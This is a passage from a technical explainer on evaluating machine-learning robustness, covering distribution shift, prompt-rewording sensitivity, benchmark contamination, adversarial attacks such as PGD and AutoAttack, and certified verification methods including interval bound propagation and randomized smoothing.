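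WILDS also cannot show how often distribution shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large performance drops. They left out several realistic shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including one between driving scenes from different places.

The drop in accuracy between hospitals is still easy to reproduce. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a network trained by the standard WILDS method reached 96.6% accuracy on new images from the training hospitals, but 78.7% and 67.3% at the two other hospitals. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026), Yajnik, Asif and Minhas tested twelve newer pathology models, which learn from large collections of slides before anyone adapts them to a task. They tested the models under eleven realistic changes and found them more robust than older networks. Accuracy still fell when the team made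 the test images less similar to the training images, and the largest models were no more resilient than mid-sized ones.

General-purpose image models have similar gaps. DINOv3 scored 90.7 on images from Europe and 76.7 on images from Africa. This 14.0-point gap is only slightly smaller than that of its predecessor, which scored 89.7 and 74.0, a gap of 15.7 points.

### Reworded questions

People can ask the assistant the same question in many ways. An evaluator measures how sensitive it is to wording by writing several prompts with the same meaning and running the whole test with each. The *spread* is the difference between the best and worst scores. The *consistency* is the share of questions that get the same answer under every wording.

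A small spread can hide poor consistency. Suppose a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly under each of two wordings. The spread is zero, but if the model gets questions 1 to 20 wrong under one wording and questions 81 to 100 wrong under the other, its answer changes on 40 questions and its consistency is 60%.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) measured how consistently a range of models answered reworded questions from established benchmarks. On average, a model gave the same answer to every wording of about 70–85% of the questions.

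Scores can also vary widely between rewordings of the same prompt. *AlienBench* (2026) has models describe alien creatures and scores how novel the descriptions are. Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 with the original prompt and 7.97 with one of five rewordings. It was the most sensitive model in the study, and with only ten responses per rewording, some of the difference may be due to chance. The prompts also may not have been equivalent. One rewording stated that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which might change what a person imagined too. But another, which used ordinary substitutes such as "picture" and "organism", still raised the score to 7.40.

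Some apparent sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. If the scoring program accepts only "B", a model that replies "the second option" gets no credit, and a small change in the prompt's format could produce many such replies. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. When another language model judged the answers, performance varied substantially less between templates than under rigid scoring rules. The paper concludes that much of the reported sensitivity may be a product of the evaluation.

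However, language models that act as judges are sensitive to the wording of their instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) analysed 50 judge prompts and found no feature of the wording that consistently made different judges agree more. It would be sensible to try several judge prompts and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

Averaging a model's scores over several wordings of a prompt gives a steadier result. *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) tested six models with 58 prompts and compared their ratings with a gold standard. For some models, the average rating across all prompts matched the gold standard better than the ratings from any single prompt. But each user sees the answer to only one wording. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites earlier research which found that even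 strong models can do much worse under the least favourable wording, and that it is often hard to predict which wording that will be. A robustness report should therefore give the worst score as well as the average.

### Did the model see the test before?

Since these tests need only queries, outsiders can run them on commercial models whose weights are secret. *BRUCE* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 on science questions with damaged images. The evaluator still has to check that the score on unaltered inputs makes sense. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions even with clean images, so damaging the images could not lower its score.

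A high starting score can also mislead if the test questions were in the training data, a problem called *contamination*. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several causes, including test files that developers collect from the web by accident, blog posts that discuss the questions, and deliberate training on the test.

Contamination can bias a robustness score in either direction. If only the original questions leaked into the training data, the model does unusually well on them, and the drop on the reworded versions exaggerates its sensitivity. If the reworded versions leaked as well, the model may look robust because it has memorised the answers to both.

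Querying a model can give reason to suspect that it has already seen a benchmark's questions. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess missing answer options. All three succeeded much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks, which suggests that they had seen some of the older questions. But they also guessed some options correctly in the new questions, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess does not prove that a model had seen the question.

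An evaluator who has the training data, a form of outside-the-box access, can check directly whether it contains the test items. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026), which presents a model that identifies animals in photographs from automatic cameras, compared its test photographs with the training images and found no exact copies. A search for near-duplicates turned up 7,042 candidates, but pixel comparisons and visual inspection ruled out all of them. The training data could also show whether the training images already included blur or noise.

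Leaked text is harder to find, because a search for shared strings of words can miss a paraphrase. Even an evaluator with all the training data might not be able to rule out contamination.

### Which cue does the model use?

Evaluators can use queries to test whether a model relies on a cue they already suspect. For example, they could paint out the hooks at the edges of X-rays and see whether the pneumonia model's diagnoses change. But it is hard to think of every cue worth testing. Li and colleagues suspected that their models used background pixels, among other cues, but did not establish which cues the models relied on under each distortion.

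Access to activations can help narrow the search. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a study of ten pathology models. For nine of them, researchers could predict which hospital an image came from with 93–99% accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) uses a *robustness index* that compares the activations for different images. The index is high if images with similar activations tend to show the same kind of tissue, and low if they tend to come from the same hospital. An evaluator can calculate it with grey-box access if the developer supplies the right activations.

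Further training can improve the index. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), fine-tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.37 for every model tested, and the scores tended towards about 0.9.

Information about the hospital could be present in a model's activations without affecting its diagnoses. An evaluator with white-box or de facto white-box access could check by altering that information inside the model and seeing whether the diagnoses change. The errors of the ten pathology models were traceable to misleading features that images from the same hospital shared, which suggests that these models did rely on where the images came from.

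## Searching for small changes that cause errors

An image classifier that copes well with blur, fog and noise can still make a mistake when someone changes every pixel by an amount too small to notice, if all the changes push the model towards the same wrong answer. Random noise almost never does this, so an evaluator has to search for the harmful change, which is much easier with gradients.

### Robust accuracy

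*Robust accuracy* is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst permitted perturbation. For a model f and n test inputs xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ:

Robust accuracy at ε = (1/n) × the number of inputs for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation and ε is the limit on its size. The threat model has to specify how to measure that size. Most tests use the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It allows a larger change to a few pixels if the others barely change.

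Nobody can try every δ. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and with up to 17 options for each, it has more than 10^3,700 permitted versions.

An attack tries some of the possible small changes to an input. If it finds an error, the input is not robust, but if it finds none, it may have missed one. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy for the inputs tested. A lower bound needs a proof, which the next section covers.

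In a small demonstration in *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test one model on 50 images. It classifies 46 of them (92%) correctly without an attack. Its accuracy is 58% under a basic attack, 54% under a better one and 52% when they add another. The estimate of the model's robustness therefore depends on which attacks they use.

Fifty images are also too few for a precise estimate, and the same model scores 59.53% on the whole test set. But a small sample can make the model look either more or less robust than it is, while a weak attack always makes it look more robust.

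### The smallest harmful change to a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation is easy to calculate. Suppose one multiplies two features by the weights 2 and −1, adds the results to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is positive. For the input (1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 = 1, so the classifier answers "yes".

An attacker who can change each feature by at most ε should lower the first feature, because its weight is positive, and raise the second, because its weight is negative. The first change lowers the score by 2ε and the second by ε, so the new score is 1 − 3ε. It reaches zero, the decision boundary, when ε = 1/3. At that point the input is (2/3, 4/3), and the score is 4/3 − 4/3 = 0.

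For any linear classifier, the smallest change per feature that reaches the decision boundary is the absolute value of the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. An image has so many pixels that this sum can be large even if every weight is small, so a tiny change to each pixel can be enough to reach the boundary.

Trying random changes is a poor way to find the error. If the limit in the example is 0.4, an attacker can change the answer, but only about 1 in 64 random changes within the limit does so. An evaluator who tried 20 of them would have a 73% chance of finding no error and wrongly counting the input as robust. The odds usually get much worse with more features, because more of them have to change in the right direction at the same time.

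### Projected gradient descent

In a deep network, the best direction depends on the current input, so attackers take several small steps and recalculate the gradient each time. The standard method is *projected gradient descent* (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give its update formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

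xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

L is the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the correct label y a low probability, and ∇ₓ L is its gradient with respect to the input. For an ℓ∞ limit, the attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original input or from a random point within the limit.
2. Run the model forwards to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient.
3. Move every feature by the step size α in the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction.
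4. Apply Π, the projection, which moves any feature that has gone too far back to the limit. For images, also keep every colour value within its valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps, then perhaps start again from another random point.

In the linear example, let ε = 0.4 and α = 0.25. The first step moves the input from (1, 1) to (0.75, 1.25) and lowers the score to 0.25. The second would reach (0.5, 1.5), but the projection brings it back to (0.6, 1.4). The score there is −0.2, so the answer changes to "no". A single step of 0.4 would have reached the same point, because a linear model's gradient is the same everywhere.

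PGD can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even if a worse error exists elsewhere within the limit. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated worse points could exist.

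The same paper uses PGD as a defence. In *adversarial training*, the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Croce and Hein later found that the most robust models they tested used variants of this method.

### When gradients mislead

PGD needs a gradient that points towards errors. Some models lack such gradients even though small changes can still cause errors, so PGD makes these models look far more robust than they are.

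Suppose the developer of the linear classifier multiplies both weights by 100. The score for (1, 1) rises from 1 to 100, but every decision stays the same and the boundary is still 1/3 away. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, has a gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct answer. The original weights give a p of 0.73, but with the new ones 1 − p is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which a computer working at ordinary precision rounds to zero. The calculated gradient is therefore zero, so PGD never changes the input and the evaluator reports that the classifier resisted the attack.

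*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published model whose gradient values were nearly all zero. The model's accuracy was 81.30% without an attack and 79.67% under an improved version of projected gradient descent (PGD) that used cross-entropy. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made PGD much more effective, and a combination of attacks lowered accuracy to 40.22%.

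Gradients can also be misleading if a model processes its input in abrupt steps. For example, a model that rounds pixel values before classifying them has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change usually makes no difference after rounding. An attacker can avoid this problem by running the model as it is but using a smooth approximation of the rounding step to calculate the gradient, a technique called *BPDA*. If a model behaves randomly, each run gives a different gradient, so the attacker averages many of them.

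Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) introduced BPDA in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

After that, more researchers tested their defences with *adaptive attacks*, which are designed for a particular defence, but these tests sometimes missed weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences from leading conferences, although the designers had tried to evaluate them with adaptive attacks. Designers may not think of the best way to attack their own defence, and they have little incentive to keep trying once an attack has failed.

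An evaluator can look for signs that an attack is faulty. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises the checklist by Carlini and colleagues as including the use of diverse attacks and a check that they have converged, meaning that further steps would achieve little. The evaluator can also raise the limit on the size of changes until the attacker could replace any image with plain grey. Accuracy should then fall to the level of guessing or below, and if it stays high, the attack is faulty.

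### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein noticed that even papers which tried to follow such guidelines overestimated robustness. They blamed the lack of a reliable test that works without adjustment for each new defence, and built one called *AutoAttack*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- *APGD-CE* is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It starts with large steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and continues from the best point so far.
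- *APGD-T* uses the same search with a different loss and aims at nine wrong labels in turn.
- *FAB* looks for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than any error within the limit.
- *Square Attack* makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients.

The loss in APGD-T is designed to avoid the vanishing gradients described above. In its basic form, it subtracts the highest wrong label's score from the correct label's score, divides the result by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and negates it. If the scores are 10, 6 and 2 and the first label is correct, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5, and multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change it.

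An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Three of the attacks need gradients, so the full test requires white-box or de facto white-box access.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, while APGD-T reduced another model's from a reported 31.4% to zero.

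Testing with PGD alone also overstates robustness, though by less. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares PGD with AutoAttack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a limit of 4/255. For eleven of its models, robust accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. This difference can change a ranking, as when one model beat another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but lost by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack.

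AutoAttack's estimate of robust accuracy can be very close to the true value. The RobustBench leaderboard includes a small network for which researchers have proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. AutoAttack gives 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. Croce and Hein nevertheless recommend AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy, using the AutoAttack score unless another attack has produced a lower one. To keep the scores comparable, Croce and colleagues accept only models that generally have non-zero gradients, don't behave randomly, and don't run an optimisation procedure while classifying an image. They say defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust.

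One of the main test sets is CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten categories such as ships and frogs. As of April 2026, the top model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 had an accuracy of 93.68% without an attack and a robust accuracy of 73.71% with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The best robust accuracy in 2020 was 65.87%. A network with ordinary training scored 94.78% without an attack and 0.0% with one. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the top model on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 42.66% with the same limit.

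The rule about other attacks affects which model ranks first. MeanSparse, which adds a step to a trained network to remove small variations in its activations, scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. An attack that used BPDA to get past the added step reduced this to 73.10%, so MeanSparse ranks second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) uses only AutoAttack scores and names MeanSparse the most robust model.

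Bunzel mainly studies how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. The 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.49% without an attack, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary model. Part of this gap arises because the robust models often use older or weaker designs, but they still averaged 7.59 points below ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. For ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the 30 robust models averaged 73.12% without an attack and 46.69% under AutoAttack. Someone choosing a model therefore needs its accuracy both with and without an attack, and a comparison with an ordinary model.

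A high rank is also weak evidence of how well a model handles other kinds of change. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with severe artificial fog. The ordinary model got 74.4% right, while the three models trained to resist small perturbations got between 22.0% and 38.8%. However, adversarial training does help on average across the corruptions in their test set.

### Searching with queries alone

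An evaluator without gradients can still search for small changes that cause errors. Many of the methods need the model's output probabilities or scores, so the evaluator must have grey-box access if the product hides them.

One approach estimates the gradient by changing one feature at a time. In the linear example, increasing the first feature from 1 to 1.01 raises the score from 1 to 1.02, which gives a slope of 2. Increasing only the second feature by 0.01 lowers the score to 0.99, a slope of −1. Three queries, including one for the original input, are enough to recover both weights. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes an attack called ZOO that similarly estimates gradients one coordinate at a time.

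A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so changing one value at a time takes 150,529 queries to estimate the gradient that one backward pass through the network provides. An attack with 100 steps would need about 15 million queries for a single image, which would take more than 17 days at ten queries per second. Attackers can use fewer queries by changing many pixels at once in random directions and averaging the results, but the estimate is noisier.

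Square Attack picks a random square in the image, shifts the colours there as far as the limit allows, and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to a wrong answer. It doesn't estimate gradients. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image, about a thirtieth of the number needed for one gradient estimate with the one-value-at-a-time method.

If the model returns only a label, the evaluator cannot tell whether a change has brought the input closer to an error. One solution is to start from an input that already gets a different label and work back towards the original. In the linear example, (1, 3) has a score of −1 and gets the answer "no". The evaluator tests the midpoint between (1, 3) and the original input (1, 1), keeps the half in which the answer changes, and repeats. After ten queries, the evaluator has located the change at (1, 2) to within about 0.002.

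That point is 1 away from the original, three times as far as necessary. To get closer, the evaluator makes small random moves around it, sees which ones still give "no", and uses them to work out which way the boundary runs. Repeating the whole procedure moves the point towards (2/3, 4/3). Each query reveals only which side of the boundary a point is on, so label-only attacks tend to need many queries.

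*Transfer attacks* need the fewest queries, as few as one per image. The evaluator trains a substitute model on similar data, uses its gradients to alter images so that it misclassifies them, and submits the altered images to the real model. The attack works only if the two models make similar mistakes. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network was 46% accurate under white-box attack and more than 64% under transfer attacks.

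Transferred attacks can still reveal errors that direct attacks miss. One model on RobustBench adds a component to an existing network whose robust accuracy is 66.56%. Under AutoAttack, the addition seemed to raise this to 71.28%. But when evaluators attacked the original network and tested the new model on the resulting images, its accuracy fell to 64.20%. The component had apparently made the model harder to attack directly without making it more robust.

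### How much gradients help

Croce and Hein report results for attacks with and without gradients on the same models. The table shows accuracy under each attack, so lower figures mean the attack found more errors. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits. All limits on the size of the changes use the ℓ∞ norm.

| Model and limit | No attack | APGD-CE: 100 steps | APGD-T: 100 steps for each of nine labels | Square Attack: up to 5,000 queries |
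|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network from Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% |
| Adversarially trained network, ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 46.8% |
| Network from Mądry and colleagues, MNIST, 0.3 | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 88.56% |
| k-winners-take-all network, CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 20.44% |

On the ImageNet model, the gradient attack APGD-CE caused errors on 51% of the images that the model had classified correctly, compared with 26% for Square Attack, which uses random search. APGD-CE took 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, while Square Attack used up to 5,000 queries. The gap was smaller on the first CIFAR-10 model, at 49% against 39%.

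An evaluator with only query access would therefore have reported a robust accuracy of 46.8% for an ImageNet model. The model's true robust accuracy is at most 27.6%, which is its score under all four attacks together. More queries would probably have narrowed the gap, since Square Attack was limited to a fixed number. But an evaluator who sees only labels, or pays for each query, might well do worse than Square Attack.

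The first two rows of the table fit Casper and colleagues' view that white-box attacks are more efficient, but the last two complicate it.

### Why white-box evaluators should also use queries

Square Attack found more errors than either gradient attack on the MNIST network and on the k-winners-take-all network. A *k-winners-take-all* network keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which activations are kept, so the gradient at one point is a poor predictor of the network's output nearby. FAB, which also follows gradients, found no errors in this network. Square Attack was less affected because it uses only the scores the model returns.

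The four attacks together reduced the network's accuracy to 18.50%. RobustBench lists 7.40%, which evaluators reached by running Square Attack 30 times alongside APGD-CE. Tramèr and colleagues attacked another network with the same defence by estimating a smoothed gradient from its outputs at many nearby points, and reduced its accuracy to 0.16%. They had full access to the model, but found queries more useful than the model's own gradients.

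Such cases were fairly common among the models that Croce and Hein tested. Square Attack lowered accuracy more than APGD-CE did on seven of the 28 CIFAR-10 models with an ℓ∞ limit. The gap was largest on the model whose accuracy APGD-T reduced to zero. That model's accuracy was 89.48% under APGD-CE and 35.82% under Square Attack, so an evaluator who had the weights but tried only APGD-CE would have overestimated its robustness much more than one who had only the model's scores and used Square Attack.

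Anyone with the weights can also run every query-based attack, usually faster and without paying for each query. White-box evaluators should run both gradient and query-based attacks, and count an input as robust only if all of them fail. If random search finds errors that a gradient attack missed, they should suspect that the gradients are misleading and design an attack for that model before they report a score.

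## Proving that small changes cannot cause errors

Even a strong attack can miss an error. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a network that still classified a handwritten eight correctly after a PGD attack with 200 steps and ten random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same limit that made the network classify the image as a two. To rule out such errors, an evaluator needs a proof that covers every permitted change.

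### Certified accuracy

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which the evaluator has proved that the model gives the correct label under every permitted perturbation. An input without a proof may still be robust, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, just as accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

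Suppose an evaluator tests 100 images, proves that 60 are robust and finds errors on 30. The robust accuracy on these images is then between 60% and 70%, because neither method settled the other ten. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack, which is 70% in this example, as an upper limit on what any proof method could certify.

The gap can be tiny or almost total, as these results from *CTBENCH* (2024) show. All the limits use the ℓ∞ norm.

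| Test set and limit | Training method | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial training with PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | About 0% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Interval bound propagation | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Interval bound propagation | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |

The first network's 0% means only that the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so the network's robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 98.97%. The other two networks went through training designed to make proofs easy.

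### Interval bound propagation

*Interval bound propagation* passes ranges through a network instead of single numbers. For each unit, it calculates the lowest and highest values that the unit could take, given the ranges in the layer before. If those ranges have midpoints m and half-widths r, a layer with weights W and constants b gives:

new midpoints = Wm + b

new half-widths = |W|r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. Most of the networks in this section then apply a *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The evaluator finds the range after a ReLU by applying the ReLU to both ends of the range before it.

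The toy loan classifier uses ReLUs too. Suppose the applicant's income and debt could each be up to £500 higher or lower than stated, so that income is between 2.95 and 3.05 and debt is between 1.95 and 2.05. The first unit, income minus debt, is then between 0.9 and 1.1. The second, debt minus half the income, is between 0.425 and 0.575. The score is twice the first minus the second, so it is at least 2 × 0.9 − 0.575 = 1.225, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. Since the cut-off is 0.75, this proves that the bank would approve every application in this range, without the evaluator having to test any of them.

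The method can also fail to prove that a safe model is safe. For example, a network might calculate y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 0.1 and be safe as long as y is positive. The two ReLU terms cancel, so y is always 0.1. But if x is between 0.9 and 1.1, interval bound propagation records only that each term is between 0.9 and 1.1. It therefore allows the first term to be 0.9 while the second is 1.1, which is impossible because both depend on the same x. This gives a range for y of −0.1 to 0.3, so the proof fails. This problem did not arise for the loan classifier because extra income raises the score through both units and extra debt lowers it through both.

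In a deep network, the ranges usually get looser with every layer. But the method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice, so developers can calculate the bounds during training and adjust the weights to tighten them. After Gowal and colleagues did this for CIFAR-10 with a limit of 2/255, intervals alone certified 44.12% of the test images, and a much slower exact solver certified 50.02%.

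Training a model to be easy to certify can make it much less accurate. On downscaled ImageNet images, with changes limited to 1/255, a network trained this way had 15.96% accuracy without an attack and 6.13% certified accuracy. An adversarially trained network had 48.48% accuracy without an attack and 29.97% under PGD, although nobody could certify it. Even if the PGD result somewhat overstated its robustness, most users would probably have been better off with the uncertified network.

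### How alpha-beta-CROWN relaxes and branches

*Alpha-beta-CROWN*, a leading verification tool, tracks how each unit depends on the input. It bounds every ReLU from above and below with straight lines and combines the lines across layers, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. When x is between 0.9 and 1.1, ReLU(x) equals x, so the tool finds that y = x − x + 0.1 = 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

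The problem is harder when x can be anywhere from −1 to 1, because the ReLU bends at zero and no single line fits it. Intervals give a lower bound on y of −0.9. With straight lines, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2 and never below αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. Replacing the ReLUs with these lines is the *relaxation*. It gives:

y ≥ αx − (x + 1)/2 + 0.1

With α = 0.5, the right-hand side is −0.4 for every x, and no other slope gives a better bound. The "alpha" in the tool's name refers to these slopes, which the tool adjusts to make the bounds as tight as possible.

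A lower bound of −0.4 is still not enough, so the tool *branches*, which means it divides the problem into cases and tries to prove each one. If x is negative, both ReLU terms are zero and y = 0.1. If x is positive, both terms equal x and cancel, so y is again 0.1. Together, the two cases complete the proof. The "beta" refers to the method of including each case's conditions in the bounds.

With unlimited time, branching can answer any such question about a ReLU network. But each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases, so 50 of them could produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. Verifiers for large networks therefore usually use methods that never certify a false claim but may fail to certify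 a true one.

An evaluator cannot calculate any of these bounds without the weights, so the proofs require white-box or de facto white-box access.

### What verifiers can handle

Developers of these tools compare them in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that alpha-beta-CROWN came first out of 13 tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving that the required property held in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182.

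The smallest network had 275 parameters, which are mostly weights, and the largest, an image classifier called VGG-16, had 138 million. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems about VGG-16, in which the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved only 123 of 200 problems about two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, with changes limited to 1/255 and 100 seconds allowed per problem. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The designers of the test had also removed easy problems.

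Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer problems were safe. This may overstate how well ACT works, because the test's designers had also removed most images with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the test may not expose tools that give false proofs. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other problems.

Time limits can make it hard to tell which of two networks is more robust. One benchmark in the competition uses two CIFAR-10 networks that differ in width. For changes of up to 2/255, alpha-beta-CROWN certified 66.04% of the test images for the narrower network and ran out of time on 6.58%. For the wider one, it certified 60.28% and ran out of time on 14.33%. The narrower network's robust accuracy is therefore between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wider one's is between 60.28% and 74.61%, so either could be more robust.

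Certified networks are also still much less accurate than the best uncertified ones. At 8/255, the better of the benchmark's CIFAR-10 networks had a certified accuracy of 35.49% and an accuracy of 57.19% without an attack. The top RobustBench model is far more accurate both under attack and without one.

The software that produces these proofs can make mistakes. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark with hidden errors that attacks such as PGD struggle to find. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so the same network can give different answers on different hardware when an input is extremely close to the decision boundary. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can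 check. Until then, it would be sensible to repeat important proofs with a second tool.

### Randomized smoothing

An evaluator can also get a certificate using only queries if the developer is willing to change how the system makes decisions. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a *smoothed* classifier from any existing one. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the original classifier on each copy, and returns the most common label.

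The smoothed classifier's answer is guaranteed to stay the same for every change with an ℓ2 size below:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and R is about 0.64.

The guarantee works because a small change to the input shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues prove that the top label's probability falls most when the original classifier has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. Even then, the probability after a shift of size d is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 could lower it from 0.9 to 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 could lower it to one half. The top label therefore still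 wins the vote for any shift smaller than 0.64.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability at 99.9% confidence. If about 90,300 of the 100,000 got that label, the lower bound would be 0.9. If the bound is one half or lower, the procedure gives no certificate. Because the confidence level is 99.9%, a certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, unlike a proof from the weights.

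The procedure needs only output labels and makes no assumptions about the network, so it works on large ones. Cohen and colleagues used it to achieve a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for a radius of 0.5, and 12% for a radius of 3. Certifying each image took 110 seconds.

These radii are small compared with the limits in the usual attack tests. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture by 4/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 6.1. A radius of 0.5 covers an equal change to every value only if each value changes by less than about a third of one brightness step, though it allows larger changes to a few pixels.

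The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the original. If a company sells an image classifier that runs once on each picture, an outsider could smooth it and certify the result, but the company's customers would still be using the unprotected version. They would benefit only if the product took the vote for every picture. Most classifiers also do badly on very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy ones. An outsider who can only send queries cannot do that, and might be able to certify only a few images.

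### What failure-free tests show

Without smoothing, an evaluator can use random tests to estimate how often a model fails. If the model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this chance is about 5%. An evaluator who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. Cohen and colleagues use the same reasoning when every sampled noisy copy gets the same label, to set a lower bound on the probability of that label under the noise.

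The limit applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the bank draws 3,000 of last year's loan applications at random, the result may not hold for applicants in a new region. Counting ten rewordings of one prompt as ten independent tests of the assistant would also be misleading.

A failure rate of 0.1% may be unacceptable. An assistant that answers a million similar prompts a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still be consistent with the result. To lower the limit to one in a billion, the evaluator would need about three billion tests without a failure.

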